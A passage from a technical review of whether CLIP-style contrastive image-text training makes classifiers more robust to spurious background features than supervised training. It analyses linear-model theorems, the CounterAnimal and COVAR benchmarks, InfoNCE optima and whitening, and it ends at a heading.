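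The mathematical version has m pairs of classes. For example, the first pair could be cows and camels, and the second boats and cars. Each pair has one core feature, equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and one spurious feature of strength α. For cows and camels, the spurious feature is +α for grass and −α for sand. In training, cows always stand on grass and camels on sand, but in the true distribution each animal is equally likely to stand on either.

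Every pair's features also occur in the images of all other classes, weakened by a factor β below 1. A photograph of a boat might show a distant cow or camel (±β) and, independently, some grass or sand (±βα). These weaker appearances are evidence that cows and grass don't always go together.

The weights again come from the covariance matrix. Multiplied by m, the animal's weight is

$$A = 1 + (m-1)\beta^2,$$

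with 1 from the animal's own pair of classes and β² from each of the other m − 1 pairs. The product of animal and ground averages α in its own pair and zero in all the others, so the ground's weight is just α. More classes, or a larger β, raise the first weight and leave the second unchanged.

A cow on sand is the hard case. Its features are +1 for the animal and −α for the ground, so its score against the cow prompt is A − α², and its score against the camel prompt is α² − A. Other classes compete as well. If the photograph has a faint boat on water in its background, and boats went with water in training, the boat prompt scores β(A + α²). With many classes, some competitor of this kind is almost always present. The model is therefore right on every image if

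$$A - \alpha^2 > \beta(A+\alpha^2), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta^2 m > \frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta} - 1 + \beta^2.$$

This condition also guarantees that the cow prompt beats the camel prompt. If classes share no features, β is zero and A is 1. In that case, the condition cannot hold if the spurious feature is at least as strong as the core feature.

For supervised learning on the same data, Xue and colleagues prove that accuracy on the true distribution is at most

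$$50\% + \frac{2}{(1+\alpha^2)(1-\beta)^2-8}.$$

A strong spurious feature lets a classifier separate the classes with very small weights. Classifying examples such as cows on sand correctly in more than a small share of the classes would require larger weights, which the max-margin classifier avoids. For α = 10 and β = 1/3, the paper gives a ceiling of 60%, but its formula gives 55%.

They don't say how many classes contrastive training needs in the same example, but putting α = 10 and β = 1/3 into the condition gives m > 1,792, or more than 3,584 classes. The table shows the scores of a cow on sand for several values of m.

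| Pairs of classes | A | Score for "cow" | Score for "camel" | Best score among other classes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56 | −44 | 44 | 52 | wrong |
| 1,000 | 112 | 12 | −12 | 71 | wrong |
| 2,000 | 223 | 123 | −123 | 108 | cow |

Below the threshold, the model gets nearly every image with a misleading background wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy is about 50%. With 500 pairs, which matches ImageNet's 1,000 classes, contrastive training has no proven advantage in this example. For that number of classes and the same β, the guarantee covers spurious features only up to α = 5.3, where the supervised ceiling rises to 90%. Changing β doesn't help much, because even at the most favourable value, about 0.62, a spurious feature with α = 10 requires more than 1,100 pairs.

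The number of classes may not be the main obstacle, since a class here is any kind of thing the captions distinguish, and web captions distinguish far more than 3,584 kinds. The assumption that captions are complete is harder to defend. In this model, every image contains some trace of every feature, so a complete caption has to state all of them, which means 3,586 features per caption just above the threshold.

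The theorems for this mechanism also assume that there is no noise and that every possible combination of features occurs equally often in training. At the threshold there are about $10^{1082}$ combinations. Xue and colleagues say they assume this to simplify the analysis, and that the conclusions extend to large enough samples with reasonable noise. In-distribution accuracy is 100% for both kinds of training, so, as with the first mechanism, better general accuracy can't explain a contrastive advantage under shift.

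### What the argument takes for granted

Four premises do most of the work in the theorems.

- The core feature varies more within a class than the spurious feature. If cows were nearly identical and grass varied widely ($\sigma_{core}$ = 0.1 and $\sigma_{spu}$ = 1), the contrastive weights would be 1.01 and about 1, and accuracy on minority examples would be 50%. A supervised classifier would now find the animal easier to use.
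- Both features have the same average strength. Only the first mechanism needs this. The second allows a much stronger spurious feature but makes up for it with many classes.
- Captions state every feature of the image in full.
- The class prompts contain nothing of the spurious feature.

The first mechanism shows how much the last premise matters. If the prompt represents the average cow in the training data and p is close to 1, the weights become 3 for the animal and 2 for the background, and accuracy on minority examples drops from 69% to 63%. Removing same-class contrast happens to lower accuracy by the same six points.

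Evidence from CLIP suggests that real prompts aren't clean. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) compares the text embeddings of bird classes with those of backgrounds, using the Waterbirds dataset. The land-bird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water. The water-bird prompt had 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. Each prompt is closer to its matching background, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt itself refers to a background, because in the linear model even a clean cow prompt scores well against an image of nothing but grass.

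They then changed the text embeddings and left the image encoder unchanged. Their method projects out the directions that describe the background, and adjusts the projection so that prompts for the same bird on land and on water end up close together. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 39.6% to 74.0% for CLIP's ResNet-50 and from 45.3% to 68.8% for ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model. Average accuracy barely changed. Much of CLIP's difficulty with these backgrounds therefore comes through the class embeddings, which the theorem assumes start from a clean prompt. *From What to How* found that prompt wording matters too, with templates and detailed descriptions improving robustness by varying amounts.

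Gupta, Das and Sethi (*BiPrompt*, 2026) still describe CLIP as vulnerable to spurious correlations in both images and text. They argue that correcting only one of the two makes the model only partly robust, and their method both suppresses background regions in the image and re-centres the class embeddings.

Xue and colleagues also argue that the advantage depends on classifying with prompts. A linear probe on the same image embeddings is a supervised classifier, so they expect it to fail for the same reasons as other supervised classifiers. Chuang and colleagues reproduce figures that can be used to test this prediction on Waterbirds and CelebA.

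| CLIP model and dataset | Worst group, prompts | Worst group, linear probe | Average, prompts | Average, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% | 7.9% | 77.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% | 11.9% | 82.3% | 94.7% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% | 65.9% | 84.4% | 97.6% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% | 28.3% | 87.6% | 94.7% |

In three of the four cases, the probe does far worse than the prompt-based classifier on the worst group, as predicted. With the larger model on Waterbirds, it does about 20 points better. The theorem on supervised learning doesn't rule this out, because it requires many more input dimensions than training images, and the probe's input is CLIP's embedding, which has a limited number of dimensions. The comparison also favours the prompts in one respect, because the probe learned from data containing the spurious correlation, while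 the prompt-based classifier was not trained on those labels.

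## The case that the objective learns spurious features all the same

The proof that contrastive training favours the cow over the grass assumes that the two features are equally strong. Wang and colleagues drop that assumption because the background can fill much of a photograph. They keep the hidden features, the linear encoders and the linearised contrastive loss, and prove that when the background feature is strong enough, the model misclassifies at least about half of the minority examples.

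### Theorem 1

In their version, the background feature averages $\mu_{spu}$ on grass and $-\mu_{spu}$ on sand, while the animal's strength stays at 1. The theorem assumes that the animal varies more than the background, that the agreement rate p approaches 1, that images and captions have at least on the order of n dimensions for n training pairs, and that

$$\mu_{spu} \geq \frac{\sigma_{core}^2+2}{2}.$$

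Under these conditions, with high probability, the error on minority examples is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, less a term that vanishes as n grows, where

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{core}^2+2-2\mu_{spu}\,p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{core}^2)^2\sigma_{core}^2+(2\mu_{spu}\,p-1)^2\sigma_{spu}^2}}.$$

The background helps on the other examples, and accuracy on them is high. When $\sigma_{core}$ = 1, the condition requires a background strength of at least 1.5. At exactly 1.5, with p close to 1, κ is about zero and the model gets about half of the minority examples wrong. At a strength of 2, the bound on the error rises to 69%.

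### Correcting the derivation

The proof contains mistakes, but its conclusion still holds. The paper's second version gives the covariance between animal and background as $2\mu_{spu}\,p-1$ and the mean of the background for a cow on sand as −1. Neither follows from the data model that Wang and colleagues state. The corrected two-step calculation below isn't in their paper.

The covariance is the average of y times $\mu_{spu}\,a$, which is $\mu_{spu}(2p-1)$. The background feature of a cow on sand averages $-\mu_{spu}$. Up to a constant, the score of such an image against the cow prompt is therefore

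$$(1+\sigma_{core}^2)(1+\zeta_1)+\mu_{spu}(2p-1)(-\mu_{spu}+\zeta_2),$$

with $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ as before. The average score is negative, and the model gets more than half of the minority examples wrong, when

$$\mu_{spu}^2(2p-1) > 1+\sigma_{core}^2.$$

The background's strength enters twice because a strong background in the training images raises its covariance with the word "cow", and a strong background in the test image multiplies that covariance. Neither factor depends on any description of the background in the captions.

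With $\sigma_{core}$ = 1 and p close to 1, the corrected threshold is √2, about 1.41, instead of the printed 1.5. The printed condition is stricter for every value of $\sigma_{core}$, because squaring its threshold gives $1+\sigma_{core}^2+\sigma_{core}^4/4$. Any background that satisfies it therefore also satisfies the corrected inequality once p is close enough to 1. For a background of strength 1.5, p must be above about 94%. The table uses $\sigma_{core}$ = 1, p close to 1 and a background that barely varies.

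| Background strength | Average contribution to a cow-on-sand score: animal, background | Minority accuracy, corrected | Minority accuracy, printed formula | Accuracy on other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1 | 69% | 69% | 93% |
| 1.41 | 2, −2 | 50% | 53% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 2, −2.25 | 45% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 2, −4 | 16% | 31% | 99.9% |

The correction makes the theorem slightly stronger, since the model fails sooner and more often than the printed formula implies. (The last lines of the proof also have Φ where they need 1 − Φ, but the statement of the theorem has it right.)

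### How both theorems can be true

At the background strength of 1 that Xue and colleagues use, the left side of the inequality is at most 1 and the right side is always greater than 1, so the animal outweighs the background whatever the agreement rate. Wang and colleagues consider background strengths from $1+\sigma_{core}^2/2$ upward, where the background outweighs the animal if p is high enough. The two theorems are consistent because they cover different regions of the same model, and the inequality gives the boundary between those regions.

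Variation among cows still gives the model limited protection in the region that Wang and colleagues study. If $\sigma_{core}$ is 2 instead of 1, the background needs a strength of 2.24 to outweigh the animal. The second mechanism of Xue and colleagues involves the same kind of comparison. An image of a cow on sand matches the cow prompt better than the camel prompt only if $1+(m-1)\beta^2$ exceeds α², so the protection comes from the animal's appearances in other classes' images.

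It is hard to say whether real backgrounds are strong enough, because the strength of a feature in a photograph has no natural unit. If every pixel counted equally, squared strength would be proportional to area, and a background would need a little more than twice the animal's area to outweigh the animal at $\sigma_{core}$ = 1. This is only a rough estimate, because a trained network doesn't simply add up pixels.

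Wang and colleagues also point out that real images contain many background features, and argue that a spurious correlation with any one of them is enough to make CLIP fail. The linear model supports a weaker version of this. Suppose that k background cues of strength 1, such as grass, a fence and a hedge, always occur together. Their contributions add up, so they act like a single feature of strength √k, and three ordinary cues are enough when $\sigma_{core}$ = 1 and p is above 83%. But an animal also has several features. If it has j of them, each varying independently with standard deviation $\sigma_{core}$, the background wins only if

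$$k(2p-1) > j+\sigma_{core}^2.$$

A single correlated cue is then never enough. The claim holds if the background offers clearly more reliable cues than the animal does. This is plausible for a small animal in a distinctive habitat, but less so for a close-up.

### The missing supervised classifier

Wang and colleagues claim in their conference abstract to have theoretical support for the view that the CLIP objective "cannot offer additional robustness". Theorem 1 shows that a contrastive model can do badly. It doesn't prove the claim, because it includes no supervised classifier for comparison, and a supervised classifier might do worse on the same data.

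The earlier example with 1,000 photographs, 50 of them minority examples, allows a rough comparison. The max-margin classifier got about 21% of new minority examples right. Strengthening the background hardly changes that figure, because the classifier can then get the same score from the background with a smaller weight, and the penalty for that weight was already negligible. The contrastive score does not adjust in this way and grows with the square of the background's strength. The contrastive figures below assume plenty of training pairs at the same 95% agreement rate.

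| Background strength | Contrastive, minority accuracy | Supervised, minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | about 21% |
| 1.5 | just under 50% | about 21% |
| 2 | 21% | about 21% |
| 2.5 | under 4% | about 21% |

At a strength of 1.5, which meets the theorem's condition on strength, the contrastive model gets about half of the minority examples wrong but is still far more robust than the supervised model. Above 2, it is less robust than the supervised model. So in the linear model, the objective can help, make no difference or do harm, depending on this strength, which nobody has measured in photographs. The harm may also occur only with the linear loss, because CLIP uses cosine similarity, which limits how large scores can get.

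### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues' main evidence is their CounterAnimal test set. They took animal names from ImageNet, downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and removed poor ones by hand. They then labelled each photograph's background as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.

Wang and colleagues chose the final groups using the accuracy of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web. (ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches. B, L, H, G and bigG denote increasing sizes, and the number is the patch width in pixels.) They kept the classes in which this model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. In each class, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group,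 and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. The final groups cover 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The differences can be large. The accuracy of the CLIP model used for the selection fell from 97.6% for polar bears on snow to 70.9% for those on grass, and from 87.8% for vultures against the sky to 41.8% for those in trees. Other CLIP models and every ImageNet model tested also did worse on the hard group.

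| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selected the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
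| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| Supervised VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. With the same ViT-B/16 network, OpenAI's CLIP loses 16.5 points from the easy group to the hard group, and the supervised model loses 10.0. But the supervised model is 12 points more accurate on the easy group, and drops tend to shrink as accuracy rises. VGG-11, an older supervised network, has nearly the same accuracy as OpenAI's CLIP on both groups. At that level of easy accuracy, only the two LAION models fall behind, by three to four points. The gap is clearer at about 85% easy accuracy, where the CLIP model trained on DFN-2B scores 70.6% on the hard group and the supervised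 ViT-B/16 scores 75.0%. CounterAnimal therefore favours ImageNet models, but by less than the difference in drops.

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 24.2 points for ViT-B/32 to 10.6 for bigG. Using five times as much unfiltered data reduced the drop by only about one point for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Filtering helped more. Training ViT-L/14 on DataComp-1B instead of LAION-2B cut the drop from 16.0 to 9.4 points, even though DataComp-1B has fewer pairs. Wang and colleagues report that these patterns also hold when they measure effective robustness.

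### Does the choice of photographs decide the ranking?

Wang and colleagues chose the hard group using a CLIP model's failures, which biases the comparison against CLIP models. Some of that model's 30-point drop is specific to the model and its prompt. The drop fell to 23.5 points when they averaged 80 prompts instead of using "A photo of a" with the class name. In a few classes, other models do better on the "hard" background. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, for instance, recognises beavers nine points more often there.

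ImageNet models also have the advantage of training on labelled examples of these 45 classes, while CLIP has to recognise them by name. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 recognises only 19% of bulbuls even on their easy background, so its trouble with that bird can't come mainly from an unusual setting.

To address the concern about selection, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with a supervised ResNet-50 as the selecting model. On the resulting dataset, CounterAnimal-I, the ranking reversed.

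| Model | CounterAnimal (CLIP selects): easy, hard | CounterAnimal-I (ResNet-50 selects): easy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1%, 52.2% | 73.7%, 53.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1%, 56.6% | 73.5%, 56.6% |
| Supervised VGG-11 | 73.4%, 56.1% | 73.8%, 46.7% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 85.0%, 75.0% | 85.1%, 66.6% |

They take this to mean that different training data contain different spurious features, so each kind of model needs its own test. That is reasonable, but it also removes CounterAnimal as evidence about the objective. A ranking that depends on which model chose the photographs can't show that either training method is less robust in general. The CLIP results are odd on this reading too. These two CLIP models lose as much on photographs chosen for a ResNet-50's failures as on those chosen for CLIP's, and only the supervised models change much between the sets.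 (Several ViT-B/32 CLIP models lose about four points more on CounterAnimal.)

A second check compares the groups with CLIP's training data. *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, the project page under the paper's earlier title, calls the groups "common" and "counter" and defines them by how often an animal appears on each background. But the groups were selected by accuracy, not frequency, so Wang and colleagues used a search tool to find the 100 images in LAION-5B that best matched each class name, and counted the backgrounds. For polar bears, they counted 17 on snow and one on grass. They found that the easy background was more common in 36 of 44 classes, although some counts are very small (one flamingo on water, none against the sky). For vultures, the backgrounds they counted don't match the ones in the dataset. Even so, the hard backgrounds seem to be mostly the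 rarer ones in web data, as one would expect if CLIP had learned the association.

### How many errors come from the background?

Images with a rarer background may also differ in other ways. For example, a flamingo is probably flying if it is against the sky and standing if it is on water. *Concept Regions Matter* gives the flamingo's pose as a likely cause of errors, and tries to measure how many errors come from the background itself.

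The method groups the patches of an image that CLIP represents similarly, hides one group at a time and records how far the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. The patches whose removal lowers the similarity most count as important. A separate program outlines the animal, and an error counts as background-driven if the important patches lie mainly outside the outline. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but similar shares of those errors were background-driven (6.2% and 7.3%). Multiplying these figures gives background-driven errors on about 2.0% of easy and 3.4% of hard photographs, so they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. About 60% of errors were confusions between similar animals, such as labeling a jaguar a cheetah.

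This probably understates the role of the background, because the method finds backgrounds that support a wrong answer but can miss those that fail to support the right one. For example, snow may help CLIP recognise a polar bear, and that help is missing on grass. If CLIP then mistakes the polar bear for another species, the important patches will lie on the animal, and the method will count the error as a confusion between species, even though CLIP might have classified the same bear correctly on snow.

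The same paper introduces COVAR, a dataset that changes the background and keeps the object. It starts from 50 ImageNet photographs in each of 33 classes. An image-editing model places each object in 20 settings, such as beaches and kitchens, to make 33,000 images. Another 11 changes to each image, including flips, crops and changes of size and viewpoint, bring the total to 396,000. On the images with new backgrounds, CLIP ViT-B/16 lost an average of 23.8 points relative to the original photographs. Three classes barely changed, and three others lost more than 50 points. Flaws in the edited images may account for part of the loss.

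The background-driven share of errors was 15.6% on these images, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. It rose to 33.9% when the object was made smaller, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%. As a share of all images, background-driven errors rose from about 7% to about 25%. The strength inequality would predict this rise if shrinking the object makes the background relatively stronger, though a small object also shows less detail. CounterAnimal excludes most images with small animals because Wang and colleagues removed photographs in which the animal didn't fill most of the frame.

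Larger models look less helpful on COVAR than on CounterAnimal. The much larger bigG was about two points more accurate than ViT-L/14 on the changed backgrounds, with both trained on LAION-2B, but both models made background-driven errors on about 6.8% of all images. *Concept Regions Matter* tests 18 variants of CLIP and its relatives but no supervised ImageNet models, so it can't show whether the contrastive objective makes the problem better or worse.

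### Training on coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues come closer to testing the objective with ColoredCOCO, a dataset of objects from nine COCO classes placed on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, each class has its own colour in 80% of images, and the other 20% use ten other colours. In the shifted test set, the objects appear on eight colours other than their class's own. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on the same images in three ways. Two used the contrastive loss, with captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the background colour. The third used labels and a new classification layer.

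| Model and training | Same colours as training | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no fine-tuning | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, captions with object | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, captions with object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16, no fine-tuning | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16, captions with object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16, captions with object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
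| ViT-B/16, labels | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing would get 11%. Most of the fine-tuned models do far worse, presumably because the eight test colours are those of the other classes and lead the models to wrong answers. The contrastive loss doesn't prevent a model from learning a simple colour cue. Naming the colour in the caption didn't help, which fits the linear model, where the weight of the background doesn't depend on whether captions mention it.

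The comparison with labels is less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest when they say that neither kind of caption gives non-trivial robustness. With object captions, the contrastive model was about 20 points better than the supervised one on shifted colours when both used ViT-B/16, but 4.5 points worse when both used ResNet-50. They give no error bars, so these differences may be noise. The captions also leave out how one cow differs from another, and the first mechanism of Xue and colleagues depends on that detail. There are only nine different object captions, so contrastive training on them is close to classification with labels.

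Wang and colleagues ran another test on MultiColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, to rule out a weak text encoder as the cause. They replaced the text encoder with a fixed code that specifies the digit and colour exactly. With two classes, and with digit and colour each matching the label in 90% of training images, the contrastive and supervised models both got about 50% right when the colours were reversed. Across 24 combinations of number of classes and correlations, their average accuracies never differed by more than about four points, and neither method was consistently ahead.

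However, the design makes a large difference unlikely. Their derivation shows that the contrastive loss with these fixed codes turns into two ordinary classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour. In practice, they added a second output for colour to a supervised classifier. The experiment therefore shows that training a classifier to predict the colour as well doesn't stop it from using the colour to predict the digit.

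## Do the theorems isolate the effect of the objective?

Xue and colleagues compare a contrastive model that classifies 69% of minority examples correctly with a supervised model that classifies at most a third correctly. The two models differ in more than the objective. The contrastive model is trained on full captions, with a linear loss and a penalty on its weights, while the supervised model is trained only on labels, with a logistic loss and no penalty. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

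### Splitting the gap

An intermediate model helps separate them. It keeps the linear contrastive loss but uses the class label as the caption, so every cow has the caption +1 and every camel has the caption −1. Its weights are then 1 for the animal and 2p − 1 for the background, the same as in the linear version of SupCon, so it also gets about half of the minority examples right when p is close to 1.

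The gap of at least 36 points therefore has two parts. Replacing the max-margin classifier with the linear loss, while using labels on both sides, adds at least 17 points, and replacing the labels with full captions adds another 19. Xue and colleagues don't make this split, but it follows from their theorems when $\sigma_{core}$ = 1 and p is close to 1.

The first part doesn't require image-text training. Suppose a supervised classifier with weights w minimises a linear loss with the same kind of penalty:

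$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,w^\top x_i+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The solution is $w=\frac{1}{\rho n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which again gives the animal weight 1 and the background weight 2p − 1, up to scale. Ordinary logistic regression with a strong penalty gives nearly the same classifier, because all scores u stay near zero, where the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is close to the straight line log 2 − u/2. Logistic regression that starts from zero and stops after one step also gives this classifier. So a supervised model can also gain those 17 points without captions.

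Xue and colleagues say that if captions are just labels, "no gains in robustness can be achieved". This holds in their model with many classes, where label captions limit accuracy to 50%, but not in the model with cows and grass. There, their theorem about captions gives about 50% accuracy on minority examples, while supervised learning can reach at most 33%. Their statement may still be right about CLIP, because CLIP's loss isn't linear.

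### What the real loss learns from labels

For InfoNCE, the loss that CLIP actually uses, it is possible to work out the best scores directly. Take an image x and a batch of captions, one of which belongs to x while the others come from other images. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption t is the right one is proportional to p(t | x)/p(t). This ratio measures how much more common the caption is for this image than in general. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model's softmax probabilities equal the true ones, so $e^{s/\tau}$ has to equal this ratio, multiplied by a factor that may depend on the image but not on the caption. The other half of the loss, which picks an image for each caption, allows a factor that depends on the caption but not on the image. Only a constant satisfies both, which gives

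$$\frac{s(x,t)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+\text{constant}.$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the caption. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) proves that CLIP's design, with two separate encoders and a dot product, can approximate any such relationship between images and captions as closely as desired, under mild conditions on the data. The result is about what large enough encoders can represent with unlimited data. It does not establish whether training finds the optimum.

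If the captions are class labels, the ratio becomes p(y | x)/p(y). With equally common classes, the model then ranks them by p(y | x), the probability of the class given the image. Ordinary supervised training with the logistic loss estimates the same probability. At the optimum, contrastive training on labels is therefore equivalent to supervised classification. (Many "wrong" captions in a batch are now identical to the right one. This raises the loss but doesn't change which scores are best.)

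This probability uses every cue that predicts the class in the training data, including the grass. In the two-feature model with a background that barely varies, the log odds of cow against camel are

$$\frac{2z_{core}}{\sigma_{core}^2}+a\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\sigma_{core}$ = 1 and p = 0.99, a sand background subtracts log 99, or about 4.6. The model then recognises a cow on sand only if $z_{core}$ is above 2.3. Among cows, $z_{core}$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the model recognises only about 10% of cows on sand. With the same label captions and the linear loss, it recognises 51%.

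We can split the gap more finely using the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, 950 of which fit the pattern. The first row of the table describes the max-margin classifier on those photographs, and the other rows assume unlimited data with the same 95% agreement rate.

| Training | Weight on animal : background | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, max-margin | 1 : 1.8 | 21% |
| Supervised or InfoNCE, labels, exact optimum | 1 : 1.5 | 32% |
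| Linear contrastive loss, labels | 1 : 0.9 | 54% |
| Linear contrastive loss, full captions | 1 : 0.45 | 71% |

About 11 points come from having enough data that the classifier no longer memorises individual photographs. Another 22 come from making the loss linear, and 17 from the detail in the captions. The largest part comes from a simplification that theorists made to solve the problem, since CLIP's actual loss isn't linear.

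The simplification matters more as the correlation gets stronger. Under the linear loss, the background's weight is a correlation, which can't exceed 1, whereas its weight in the exact class probability is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. At an agreement rate of 99.95%, roughly where the max-margin theorem starts to apply, InfoNCE with label captions gets about 0.3% of minority examples right at its optimum, while the linear loss gets 50%.

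More variation among cows (a larger $\sigma_{core}$) also gives the animal more weight relative to the background with full captions and the linear loss, but in the exact class probability it makes the animal less informative and shifts weight to the background. At p = 0.99, classifying by the exact probability gives a minority accuracy of about 80% when $\sigma_{core}$ = 0.5, 10% when it is 1, and practically zero when it is 2.

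### Why detailed captions remain an open case

The argument of Xue and colleagues depends on detailed captions, and the exact optimum gives no single answer for such captions. If the captions are complete and the noise is very small, each caption fits essentially one scene, and the best score falls as the squared distance between the image's features and the caption's features grows. In the linear model, the prompts for cow and camel are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An image of a cow on sand is equally far from both prompts in the background direction, so only the animal affects which prompt scores higher. Minority accuracy is then 84%, 15 points higher than under the linear loss.

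However, the second number in both prompts is zero, which describes ground halfway between grass and sand. If $\sigma_{spu}$ = 0.1, zero is ten standard deviations from either kind of ground, so such captions almost never occur in training. The loss then hardly constrains the scores for these prompts, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates.

A real prompt such as "A photo of a cow." may instead work like a short caption that some training images have. If people are equally likely to write such captions for any image, the best score for the prompt is again the class probability, and minority accuracy is again 10% at p = 0.99. The same data and loss can therefore lead to a minority accuracy of 84% or 10%, depending on which training captions the prompt resembles. This problem doesn't appear in the linear model because its encoders treat a prompt as just another vector.

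### Training both sides with the same regularisation

A fairer comparison would give image-text training and label supervision the same regularisation. None of the recent papers closest to this question does that, though some show how much regularisation matters by itself.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study whitening, which rescales and rotates the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. Their starting point is that the max-margin classifier favours features with high variance. In whitened coordinates, it minimises

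$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the weight on direction k and $\lambda_k$ is the original variance in that direction. A direction with a large variance therefore costs little to use. Whitening sets every $\lambda_k$ to 1, which removes this advantage.

They test this on simulated data in which the spurious feature is five times as strong as the core feature and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. Both features vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.1 before scaling. Ordinary logistic regression relies heavily on the spurious feature. After whitening, accuracy on the worst group is nearly perfect when there are fewer noise features than training examples. When there are more, it is still much better than without whitening. Their theorem gives the limiting weights, which in this example make a typical core feature contribute about 46 times as much to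 the score as a typical spurious one. The classifier is trained on the same labels with and without whitening, so the improvement doesn't depend on contrastive training or captions.

But the theorem applies only when the core and spurious features vary equally, whereas Xue and colleagues assume that cows vary much more than grass. The calculation extends to their case. With more features than examples, the whitened max-margin classifier gives every training example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side, so it fits the labels as a regression would, and its limiting weights are those of least-squares regression. These are $1+\sigma_{spu}^2-r^2$ for the animal and $r\sigma_{core}^2$ for the background, where r = 2p − 1. With $\sigma_{core}$ = 1, $\sigma_{spu}$ = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the weights are 0.20 and 0.90. Whitening cancels the advantage a background gets from being strong, but the background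 still gets more weight here because it is more reliable than the animal.

The same calculation works for contrastive training with full captions. Whitening the images and captions replaces the covariance matrix C in the score with its inverse, giving $z^\top C^{-1}z'$. For the clean cow prompt (1, 0), the animal's weight is 1.01 and the background's is −0.9, so grass now lowers the score for "cow". If the prompt is the average cow in the training data, (1, 0.9), the weights are 0.20 and 0.90, the same as for the whitened supervised classifier.

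| Classifier | Weight on animal : background | Minority accuracy | Accuracy on other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear contrastive loss, clean prompt | 2 : 0.9 | 71% | 93% |
| Whitened contrastive, clean prompt | 1.01 : −0.9 | 97% | 54% |
| Whitened contrastive, average training cow as prompt | 0.2 : 0.9 | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |
| Whitened supervised | 0.2 : 0.9 | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |

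These figures assume unlimited data for the contrastive models and leave out the noise that the supervised model memorises. With whitening on both sides, the contrastive and supervised models become the same classifier, apart from the choice of prompt. Whitening also removes the threshold that Wang and colleagues found, because a stronger background gets a proportionally smaller weight.

*When to Align, When to Predict* (Van Assel, Regev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing objectives on equal terms. It compares alignment, which gives matching inputs similar embeddings, with prediction, which reconstructs one input from the other. Both use paired data, such as images and captions, and both can keep only some of the shared features because the embedding has limited room. In the paper's linear model, alignment whitens both inputs and keeps the features most correlated between them,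 regardless of their variance. Prediction whitens only its source, so it also favours features with a large variance in the target. It can therefore keep an irrelevant feature over a better correlated one because the irrelevant one has more variance.

In one simulation, prediction lost the signal once the irrelevant features had a correlation of about 0.15 across the two inputs, while alignment kept it until the correlation reached about 0.75. Linear encoders trained with InfoNCE also failed only at a high correlation. On COCO photographs and captions, however, predicting the caption from the image was about 10 points more accurate than alignment when the images were clean. That experiment had one run per condition and used VICReg for alignment, not CLIP's loss. The irrelevant features in the theory are also uncorrelated with the signal. They can take up room in the embedding that the signal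 needs, but they don't mislead a classifier about the class the way grass does.

### Nonlinear networks

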